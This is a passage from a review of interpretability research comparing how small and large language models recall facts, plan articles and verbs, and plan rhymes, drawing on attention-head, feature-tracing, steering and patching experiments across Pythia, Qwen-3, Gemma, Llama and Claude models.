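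The missing part could be a narrow rule in the model, perhaps one that recognizes the letters A to D. It could also be a general mechanism that the researchers described imperfectly.

For numbers, most of the problem seems to lie in the model. Chinchilla answered poorly when the labels were 1 to 4, even without any intervention. In an informal check, the researchers found that the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers, although the information to copy seemed to be there. A better description of the heads would not turn what they do into a general method for labelled lists. The change of format may also have contributed, because the researchers had to reword the end of the prompt and write the labels differently.

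The result for random letters is harder to interpret. The queries and keys still pointed in roughly the same directions but deviated less from their averages. This looks more like one mechanism that responds weakly to unfamiliar labels than four unrelated rules. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on many more lists labelled A, B, C, D than lists with arbitrary letters. But they derived the three dimensions only from prompts with the usual labels, so they would have missed any dimension that matters only for other letters.

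Researchers could test this by deriving the dimensions from prompts with many different labels. If a few dimensions then explained the heads' attention to new random letters as well as their attention to A to D, the gap would have been in the explanation. If each set of labels needed its own dimensions, that would be evidence that the model uses narrower rules. Mixed labels such as 1, 2, C and D, which Lieberum and colleagues mention as an unusual case, would help show whether the heads follow each label's position in the list or its identity.

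## Recalling facts and word meanings: additive lookups and shared concepts

In the tasks with names and answer letters, the model can copy the right answer from the prompt. To name the country where the Colosseum stands, a model of any size must have stored the fact in its parameters, because no calculation leads from "Colosseum" to "Italy". But the method it uses to retrieve stored facts can be more or less general.

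### Four mechanisms, one answer

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how Pythia-2.8B retrieves facts, using 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Each prompt has a subject (the Colosseum) and a relation (is in the country of). The prompts covered ten relations, including the city a landmark is in and the sport a person plays. They used only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it usually ranked first.

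Earlier studies had found that MLPs near the subject's last token add many known facts about it to the running vector, before the model reaches the relation. At that point the vector for "Colosseum" may carry Rome and ancient ruins as well as Italy. Chughtai and colleagues found four mechanisms that act at the final position, where the model has to pick out Italy:

- *Subject heads* attend to the subject and copy facts about it, even irrelevant ones. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".
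- *Relation heads* attend to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as Italy, Spain and Egypt, without favouring the right one.
- *Mixed heads* attend to both and usually favour the right answer.
- *MLPs* raise many answers that fit the relation, again without favouring the right one.

A small example shows how these add up. The scores, or logits, are invented:

| Mechanism | Italy | Spain | Rome |
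|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Mixed heads | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| MLPs | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 9.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The subject heads alone would make Rome the top answer, and the relation heads or the MLPs alone would make it Spain. Only Italy gets support from all four. If these were the only candidates, the totals would give Italy a probability of about 95 per cent.

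For this prompt, the real model ranked Italy first, Albania second and Rome third. This order is expected if some components promote countries and others promote facts about the Colosseum. Among components that raised the correct answer's score, subject heads contributed 18 per cent of the total across all prompts, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent.

Chughtai and colleagues also blocked each mechanism's direct effect on the answer. For the country prompts, this raised the model's loss, which is higher when the right answer is less probable, to between three and eight times its normal value. The effects varied more for other relations, and blocking the relation heads raised the loss by only 11 per cent for questions about a food's main nutrient.

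Retrieval therefore looks like a collection of heuristics, but ones that apply much more broadly than the arithmetic neurons in Llama 3 8B. A relation head for countries can help with any landmark, and combining "facts about this subject" with "answers of this kind" works for many pairs of subject and relation. Adding up simple rules can even give exact answers. In an example from Chughtai and colleagues, a model tests whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 if the number is even, adding 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always subtracting 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, so 12 gives 0.5, while 8 and 9 each give −0.5.

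Stored facts apply more narrowly, since models that learn "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues suggest this happens partly because the mechanisms they found run only from the subject to the answer. Training on a sentence about A strengthens the route from A to B but not a route from B to A.

They also think that the name task from the previous section has an additive part that researchers missed. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of "Mary" and "John", which cancels out anything that raises the scores of all names equally. But to predict that a name comes next, a model also has to score names above other words.

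### A more selective head in Pythia-6.9B

Chughtai and colleagues found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but the relation heads in Pythia-6.9B were often more selective. One of them favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation. Other heads had apparently already copied facts about the player to the word "sport". When the researchers blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player.

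They conclude that larger models probably have more sophisticated circuits. The evidence is thin. They call the finding preliminary and describe only one such head in detail, though mixed heads in Pythia-2.8B also seemed to receive some information about the subject in this way. If the difference is real, the larger model adds a step to the additive mechanism and keeps the rest.

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, also describe a common set of steps for recalling facts in models from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

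### Warsaw or London

A prompt can contradict a fact that a model has stored. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave Pythia and GPT-2 models about 63,000 prompts that state a false capital for a country, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for that country's capital. A model could answer Warsaw from memory or copy London from the prompt.

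Among Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, larger models gave the memorised answer more often. The change began with the countries that appear most often in the training data and spread to rarer ones as the models grew.

Copying works for any city in the prompt, while memory covers only stored facts, so the larger models relied more on the less general mechanism. But they could still copy. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) replicated the study and found that stating the false capital twice made Pythia models of every size choose it in 85 to 97 per cent of cases.

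The replication covered 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, and added five kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or founded a company. Across all the models, the correlation between model size and the rate of memorised answers was 0.53 (0.48 for capitals alone). The correlation varied between families, from an average of 0.20 in GPT-2 to 0.85 in the Qwen3 base models, and in Pythia it was negative for company headquarters.

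Part of the trend arises because larger models recall more facts. Without a false statement in the prompt, Pythia's accuracy over all six kinds of fact rose from 13 per cent at 160 million parameters to 53 per cent at 12 billion. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so they had no stored answer to compete with a false one in the prompt. Differences in recall matter less for capitals, because models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85 per cent of them.

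The effect of frequency disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which gave memorised answers about as often for rare countries as for common ones. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that because Qwen3's training data is over a hundred times larger than Pythia's, even rare facts may have appeared often enough for these models to store them firmly. Alternatively, the frequency estimates, which come from general word counts, may not match Qwen3's data.

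The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect than model size. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital with the original wording, but did so 95 per cent of the time when the prompt became "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The figures for Qwen3-32B were 2 and 95 per cent. A single prompt is therefore hardly enough to compare how strongly models of different sizes prefer memory.

These results cover only the models' answers, and a larger model could give more memorised answers without retrieving them differently. To study the mechanism, Yu and colleagues searched for attention heads that control whether a model gives the memorised answer or copies one from the prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, they found a head in layer 15 that promotes the memorised capital. Multiplying part of its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers copied from the prompt from 26 to 86 per cent and lowered the share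 of memorised answers from 43 to 4 per cent.

This head is specialised for geography. The words it promotes most are largely geographical, and the same intervention did not work on a broader set of facts, such as which company makes a product, where it lowered the rate of both memorised and copied answers.

Researchers have had less success finding such heads in Llama 3.1 8B. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. In GPT-2 small, multiplying two heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, similar interventions on the most important heads raised it only from 15 to 22 per cent.

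Pythia-6.9B, which is nearly as large as the Llama model, had specialised heads, so these results don't show that larger models spread the work over more heads. Dotsinski and colleagues also suspect that their method, which converts each component's output directly into token scores, may miss some of what happens in Llama.

### From Dallas to Austin by two routes

Some questions require two stored facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that, in the same forward pass, the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, while also using a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

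On the longer path, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features raise the score of "Austin". The shortcut runs from Dallas to Austin without the Texas step. This heuristic helps only with Dallas, while the longer path can use the same steps for other cities.

The researchers tested the longer path by changing the model's features. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, and the model named the capital of another state. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento".

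If the shortcut alone had produced "Austin", replacing Texas should have made no difference. However, the researchers set the features to unnatural strengths, so the test doesn't measure how much each path normally contributes. Some replacements, none of them US states, needed a stronger signal than California did. The longer path is more general than the shortcut, but may work best for the kind of place in the original question.

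A large commercial model can therefore acquire a general path and still keep a shortcut. The general path may not need a large model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that the circuits for such questions in Gemma-2 2B look similar to those in Claude, which they call a vastly larger model. They make this comparison in passing, based on earlier work, and do not measure the similarity.

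### One concept in three languages

Claude 3.5 Haiku also reuses features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, while separate features represented the language and helped select the right word. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active in all three languages.

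To check that the model used these features, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with English features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual to change the answer.

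One prompt can't show how common such sharing is, so they took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded which features became active anywhere in each version. For two versions of a paragraph, with sets of active features A and B, the overlap in a given layer is

intersection over union = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where the top counts the features active in both versions and the bottom counts those active in at least one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 features are active in the English version, 60 in the French one and 20 in both. The overlap is 20 / 100, or 20 per cent. Some features are active in almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

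In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers overlapped much more between languages. The overlap was lower in a smaller model. The gap between the two models was largest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in the smaller model.

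This directly compares reuse, one of the three signs of consolidation. A model that represents smallness once, rather than separately for each language, has replaced several narrow features with one that covers more contexts. Like Claude's lookup feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, this feature can work in texts that share few or no words.

But size may not explain the whole difference. A larger model might share more features just because it has seen more Chinese, for instance. The features come from transcoders, so part of the difference could also reflect how well each model's transcoder separates concepts.

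The comparison is even weaker evidence about shared procedures. Intersection over union counts active features, whether or not they affect the answer. In the example with "small", only 10 of the 27 features were important enough to appear in the simplified circuit diagrams for all three languages, though twice as many were active in all three. The researchers tested the causal role of shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku but do not report the same test for the smaller model.

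A shared concept can also be part of a narrow rule. A model that stores "the opposite of small is large" once for all languages needs fewer entries, but it still looks up the answer. A general operation for opposites would have to work for many words. Replacing "small" with "hot" gives some evidence of such an operation, though the model could have stored both pairs. In Claude, the step from small to large seems to depend on a change in where attention heads attend, which the researchers' method does not trace. They can show that the languages share the concepts before and after that step, but not how the model gets from one to the other.

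## Planning one word ahead: Qwen-3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

In the recall tasks, the model had to write the fact it retrieved right away. Sometimes a model has to work out a word one step before writing it. English has "an accountant" but "a biologist", so when a model is about to name a profession, the right article depends on a noun it hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen used such choices to look for planning in five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models belong to one family and the method was the same at every size, so the study meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison.

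### Forward and backward planning

Planning is latent if it happens inside the network, without the model writing out a plan. Hanna and Ameisen require an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word later, with at least one other token in between.
- *Backward planning*: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that fit it, such as "an" before "accountant".

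The second condition excludes cases in which a model represents a later word but doesn't use it to choose the words before it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has not planned backward.

Earlier studies often counted a model as planning if a probe could predict its later output from its current activations. Hanna and Ameisen give the counterexample of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future numbers, even though the model only has to add 2 each time.

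In an experiment with children's stories, Hanna and Ameisen also found information that probes can detect but models probably do not use. The models read a story's first sentence and wrote a second that introduced an animal. Probes on the activations at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals Llama 3 8B and some of the Qwen-3 models would choose. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal in fewer than 10 per cent of cases and mostly kept the original. The words before the animal were not specific to it either, since "a small, curious" could describe many animals besides a fox.

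*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found a similar gap with rhymes. In three model families, probes at the end of a couplet's first line could read the coming rhyme, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that point.

### From "accountant" to "an"

For the article task, Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They put a completed example before each one ("Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist") because the models otherwise did not continue with an article.

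They traced the models' features with transcoders, much as Anthropic's researchers did in Claude. In Qwen-3 14B, the path at the final "is" runs as follows:

1. The description activates features for accountants.
2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its beginning, "acc".
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an", and the model writes "an".

The features in the first step appear to represent accountants in any context, not only when the model is about to name one. The model therefore reuses an ordinary concept for planning.

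### Why "an" is the informative case

Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a", so a model that always writes "a" would get 77 per cent of the articles right without planning the noun. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of nouns beginning with a vowel sound for which the model chooses "an". A model that always writes "a" would score zero on this measure.

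Small models had shown this bias before. The LessWrong post *We found an neuron in GPT-2* describes looking for prompts that GPT-2 would continue with "an", giving up on GPT-2 small, and moving to GPT-2 large. The larger model gave "an" a probability of 64 per cent after a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree and the start of a matching sentence about an apple tree. Even GPT-2 large predicted "an" too rarely, and the post suggests that smaller models may fall back on the more frequent "a".

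All five Qwen-3 models had a recall above 80 per cent for "a". On the nouns that need "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Recall for "an" rose gradually in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and exceeded 80 per cent in the one with 14 billion.

When the researchers supplied the right article, which is itself a hint, even the smallest models often completed the sentence with the expected noun. The smaller models' failures were therefore not simply due to missing knowledge of the nouns.

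### Weakening and strengthening the plan

To test whether the path matters, Hanna and Ameisen used a rule to find planning features automatically. A feature counted if it was active at the final "is" and either promoted the planned noun or responded to it in at least five of the ten examples that activated it most. They set these features to zero on the problems a model had got right. The probability of the correct article fell, but only for nouns that take "an".

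The models therefore seem to need no plan to write "a". This suggests that the larger models keep the small models' rule, "write *a*", and add planning that overrides it when the noun requires "an".

The researchers multiplied the planning features by five on the problems that each model had got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying an inactive feature has no effect, so these models must have represented the planned noun at least weakly on many of the problems they failed. The connections from the noun to the article must also have worked, since strengthening the features was enough to change the choice. Multiplying randomly chosen active features instead did not improve performance.

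The number of active planning features points to the same weakness. On nouns that take "an", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had many planning features active when they succeeded and far fewer when they failed. The largest model had many in both cases, and the two smallest had few in either. So from 4 to 14 billion parameters, the main change appears to be that an existing mechanism switches on more reliably. Llama 3 8B made arithmetic errors for a similar reason. Its rules were present but supported the right answer too weakly. However, the feature counts depend on how well each model's transcoders capture its concepts.

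Hanna and Ameisen's tests imply that planning features affect the choice of article mostly through later features, such as those that promote "an". An "accountant" feature could also raise the score of "an" directly, if the vector it writes happened to resemble the one for that token. Together with a general mechanism that promotes both articles wherever one is due, this would be enough to select "an". To test for this direct effect, they changed the planning features while freezing all the others, which leaves only the direct contribution. Ablation then did less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it.

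Hanna and Ameisen also activated planning features in the middle of unrelated stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it, which the researchers take as further evidence that the features don't promote articles directly. The result also shows that forward planning can work without backward planning, since the features for a noun can make a model write it without making the model build a sentence around it.

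### The right number with the wrong verb

In the second task, a model has to complete sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". It needs the result of the subtraction before it writes the verb. The researchers switched off the models' written reasoning, so they could not work out the number in text first. "Are" is right for every answer except 1, so the informative cases are those that require "is".

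The two smallest models failed on "is", and the one with 4 billion parameters scored just below chance. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were always right. When "is" was correct, features for the number 1 activated features that promote the verb. Ablating the number features lowered the probability of "is", and boosting them raised it. As with articles, the effects were weaker when the researchers froze the other features.

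The smaller models could do the subtraction. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number nearly every time, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". But a model writes the number one forward pass after the verb, so the test shows only that small models can compute the number by the time they write it, not whether they had already computed it when they chose the verb.

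When the correct answer was 3 but the researchers supplied the wrong verb, "is", the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to write 1. Larger models follow agreement more closely than smaller ones, even when it leads to a wrong number. The 32-billion-parameter model was tested only on its behaviour, because it had no transcoders.

A model could also choose the verb without representing the answer, for instance through a separate mechanism that detects whether more than one dog remains. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call this improvisation in *What's the plan?*. They tried to distinguish it from planning in Gemma 3 27B, using questions about keys and other objects whose answer was either 1 or 3. At the question mark, they added a vector meant to move the model from one answer to the other. In one direction, this changed the verb in 53 per cent of cases but never the number.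 In the other direction, the verb and the number each changed in about 9 per cent of cases. They see suggestive evidence of planning, but a verb that changes while the number stays the same fits improvisation at least as well. Hanna and Ameisen's evidence is more direct, because they changed features for the number.

### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

A Spanish noun's grammatical gender determines whether its article is "el" or "la". For example, "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") should be completed with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 411 such nouns, of which 188 take "la". Recall of "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 60 per cent, and the models did not always get even "el" right.

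Changing the planning features had little effect on the Spanish articles, mainly because Hanna and Ameisen found few such features to change. The ones they did find responded to the English word for the object. Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for smallness worked in several languages, but a concept shared with English is not enough to choose a Spanish article. The English word "octopus" has no gender, so the model also has to connect the concept to the Spanish noun. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

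The researchers therefore tried Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "a loaf of bread". Different nouns take different measure words, so the model again has to anticipate the noun. They suppressed the planning features in one sentence and activated those from another, for example replacing a bird with a painting. The measure word changed to the expected one in about 20 per cent of cases in the smallest model, and the rate generally rose with size to 52 per cent. The test used only ten sentences, but it extends the finding beyond English. Direct effects accounted for about half of the change, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

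### Is "an accountant" a single phrase?

A sceptic could say that the model has stored "an accountant" as one long word spanning several tokens, so writing "an" is like writing the first syllable and involves no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the verb task shows the same pattern, and that "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a stored unit. The reply is not conclusive, because 1 is the only answer that takes "is", so a model could have stored "is 1" as a pair.

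The objection also bears on how general the mechanism is. A model that stored each noun with its article would have something like a lookup table, while a rule about sounds would cover every noun. In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with made-up words on Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

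The researchers looked for a direction in the models' word vectors that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from the rest. To check that it tracked sound rather than spelling, they fitted it to regular words such as "apple" and "banana" and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It classified at least 95 per cent of the exceptions correctly in each model. They then created artificial words by generating random vectors that resembled those of real words, and varied only their position along this direction. When asked to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a …" that ended with one of these words, the models shifted from "a" to "an" as the word's vector moved towards the vowel side.

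The models cannot have stored an article for a made-up word, so in these models, at least, the choice follows a rule that extends to new words, although they still preferred "a" more strongly. Because the made-up word was already in the prompt, this experiment tests the rule about sounds, not whether the models can choose a noun in advance.

### Signs of planning in smaller models

Kim and Lee tested that ability separately, on passages from Wikipedia. They predicted the word after an article from the activations just before the article, and their five best guesses included the right word about 90 per cent of the time. When they changed the part of this forecast that represents the word's first sound, the models switched articles in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. The figure was 86 per cent in Llama 3.3 70B, so a similar mechanism operates in models of very different sizes.

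This seems to conflict with the Qwen-3 results, in which the smallest models never chose "an". But Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly. Their results therefore show how small models choose an article when they succeed, but little about how often they succeed.

Maar and colleagues claim more explicitly that planning begins at 1 billion parameters. They took pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart" and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. At the end of a question about an eye, they steered the model towards "heart" by adding the average difference between the activations for the two nouns. In all 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, the answers then contained "an" less often and "a" more often. Steering towards "eye" had the opposite effect.

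A model can shift towards "an" under such an intervention and still write "a" too often without one, so the results are compatible with Hanna and Ameisen's. The average difference between two sets of questions may also include a preference for one article as well as the noun, which Hanna and Ameisen's features separate. Maar and colleagues agree that planning is weaker in smaller models, so the disagreement is mostly about how reliable a mechanism must be to count as planning.

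### Planning abilities arrive one task at a time

Qwen-3 became reliable on the English verbs at 8 billion parameters and on the English articles at 14 billion, but not on the Spanish articles at any size. In the same study, even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely planned ahead for the rhyme when writing a line of verse. If the models had acquired one general ability to plan, success on one agreement task should have carried over more readily to the others.

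Models that had gone through instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) were slightly worse at choosing "an" than versions that had not, but much better at choosing "is". Hanna and Ameisen think this is because the article task resembles ordinary text, while the verb task involves mathematics, which instruction tuning emphasises.

Other models also show specialised mechanisms. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Kim and Lee found that the direction controlling the choice between "a" and "an" had only weak and inconsistent effects when they asked models outright whether a word began with a vowel sound. A rule can therefore apply to every noun, even invented ones, and still be used mainly for one task.

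Hanna and Ameisen see a common pattern in the successful circuits, in which features for a planned word activate later features that prepare for it. But the model has to learn this preparation separately for each kind of context. They argue that whether it does so depends on its capacity, how complex and common the task is, and how much learning the task reduces its training loss. Larger models plan on more tasks and learn the common ones first. They describe these as "piecemeal planning abilities" without a unified mechanism.

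## Planning a rhyme: Claude 3.5 Haiku and open models

To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to look one word ahead. A rhyming couplet can require it to look a whole line ahead, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes and makes sense. A model could start the line without planning its ending and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to use the first method, but found that it used the second.

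### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The plan developed in four steps:

1. At "it", features for the sound of the line's ending become active.
2. At the line break, before the model has written any of the second line, these activate features for words that rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".
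3. When the model is about to write "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons.
4. At the end of the line, they activate features that promote the word "rabbit" itself.

By Hanna and Ameisen's definitions, the third step is backward planning and the last is forward planning. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line lacked the original's comparison, so the planned word had shaped the middle of the original line as well as its end.

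In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". With "green" the next line became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected plan overrode the rhyme.

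The 70 per cent figure covers only the last word of each line, and some lines lead up to that word better than others. A meadow leads naturally to "green", but "Who loved to chat like a rabbit" would work with many animals. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

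The model had two candidates at the line break, which looks like the beginning of a search. The experiments don't show that it evaluated them by their consequences, as a search would, for example by comparing the lines they lead to.

### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in the five Qwen-3 models they had tested on articles. They had a larger Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so the models were unlikely to have memorised the couplets. Larger models rhymed more often. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed exactly about 60 per cent of the time, or about 80 per cent if pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page", are included. After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", it wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the smallest model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing", which does not rhyme.

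The larger models' circuits make little use of the rhyme when the second line begins. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and Qwen-3 14B ends the second with "laid". Late in the second line, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and carry forward the features for its sound, which raise the score of "laid".

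When the researchers strengthened, near the start of the second line, the features for an approaching line end, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers strongly reversed these features instead, the same models rhymed in fewer than 20 per cent of the couplets they had originally rhymed.

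This circuit is a fairly general way to rhyme, even though it involves little planning and doesn't choose the last word in advance. It can carry forward many different sounds, much as the name-mover heads in GPT-2 small can copy nearly any name. Qwen-3 represents an ending such as "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, so different rhymes could share these features.

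### Does the line prepare for the new rhyme?

Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line. They reversed the features for the original rhyme's sound and added those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, showing forward planning.

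The intervention also changed the words in between, and in these two models it changed them more than ordinary random sampling did. But different words don't necessarily prepare for a different rhyme. Suppose that the researchers steer a model from "laid" towards "night". If the line becomes "Hope flickers softly in the", it leads naturally to "night". If it becomes "Hope lingers where the shadows", the words have changed without making "night" any easier to reach. (These two lines are invented.)

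To distinguish these cases, the researchers removed the last word from the original line and the steered one, then had the model complete both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more common after it than after the original line, but it was about equally common after both. Without steering, the model completed even the steered line with the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases.

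The new words gave the new rhyme no clear advantage, which counts against strong backward planning. In Claude's couplet, by contrast, "like a starving" suits "rabbit" much better than "habit". The Qwen-3 result does not rule out weaker planning. The two largest models showed slight differences in the expected direction, and the researchers' rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them. A model also has less to prepare for when it plans a sound rather than a word. Dozens of words rhyme with "stayed", so the model can choose one late in the line.

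### Short phrases such as "in the night"

A few of the circuits in Qwen-3 14B did contain features for a particular word shortly before the model wrote it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the model uses such features to plan a short phrase instead of a whole line.

They activated these features in the middle of sentences from children's stories. In one story, a girl saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature active, she instead "saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream".

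The larger models wrote the chosen word more often, and when they did so in a coherent sentence, they were more likely to adapt the words before it. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, at most 10 per cent of outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the words before it. The features also appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Hanna and Ameisen think the features may be an early form of a mechanism that becomes more reliable in larger models, but say they are highly uncertain.

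### What the line break contains, and what models use

Claude's plan appeared at the line break, so Ma and Rui looked for a plan at the same position in Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion) and Llama-3 (1 to 70 billion). They trained probes to predict the rhyming word and compared a probe at the line break with one at the first word of the second line. If the model builds a special representation of the rhyme at the line break, the probe there should do better.

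The gap between the probes grew with size in all three families. In Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters had no clear gap, but the largest model in each family had one.

To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" but replaced its activations with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the patch worked, the model wrote something like "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

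| Model | Parameters (billions) | Patch at last word | Patch at line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 1 | 7 |
| | 1.7 | 15 | 2 |
| | 4 | 42 | 7 |
| | 8 | 53 | 2 |
| | 14 | 63 | 7 |
| | 32 | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 | 1 | 37 | 1 |
| | 4 | 78 | 0 |
| | 12 | 90 | 0 |
| | 27 | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 | 1 | 59 | 2 |
| | 3 | 87 | 0 |
| | 8 | 79 | 0 |
| | 70 | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to a patch at the line break. The other models that could be redirected took the rhyme from the last word of the first line, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

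In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information between the two positions. When the researchers passed on only what these heads had copied from the other rhyme word, 57 per cent of completions switched, compared with 63 per cent when they replaced everything at the line break in the most effective layer. All these figures are imprecise because they come from five pairs of couplets with 20 completions each. The confidence interval for the 63 per cent figure, for example, is 48 to 78 per cent.

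Maar and colleagues found much the same pattern with a different method and many more couplets. They steered the models between ten rhyme sounds the same way they had steered them between nouns such as "eye" and "heart". Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

They also blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the line break, the last word, or both. The model could still rhyme and prepare for the rhyme well when they blocked either one, and failed only when they blocked both. The information therefore remains available at the last word even in a model that also uses the line break.

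### Weak preparation in every model

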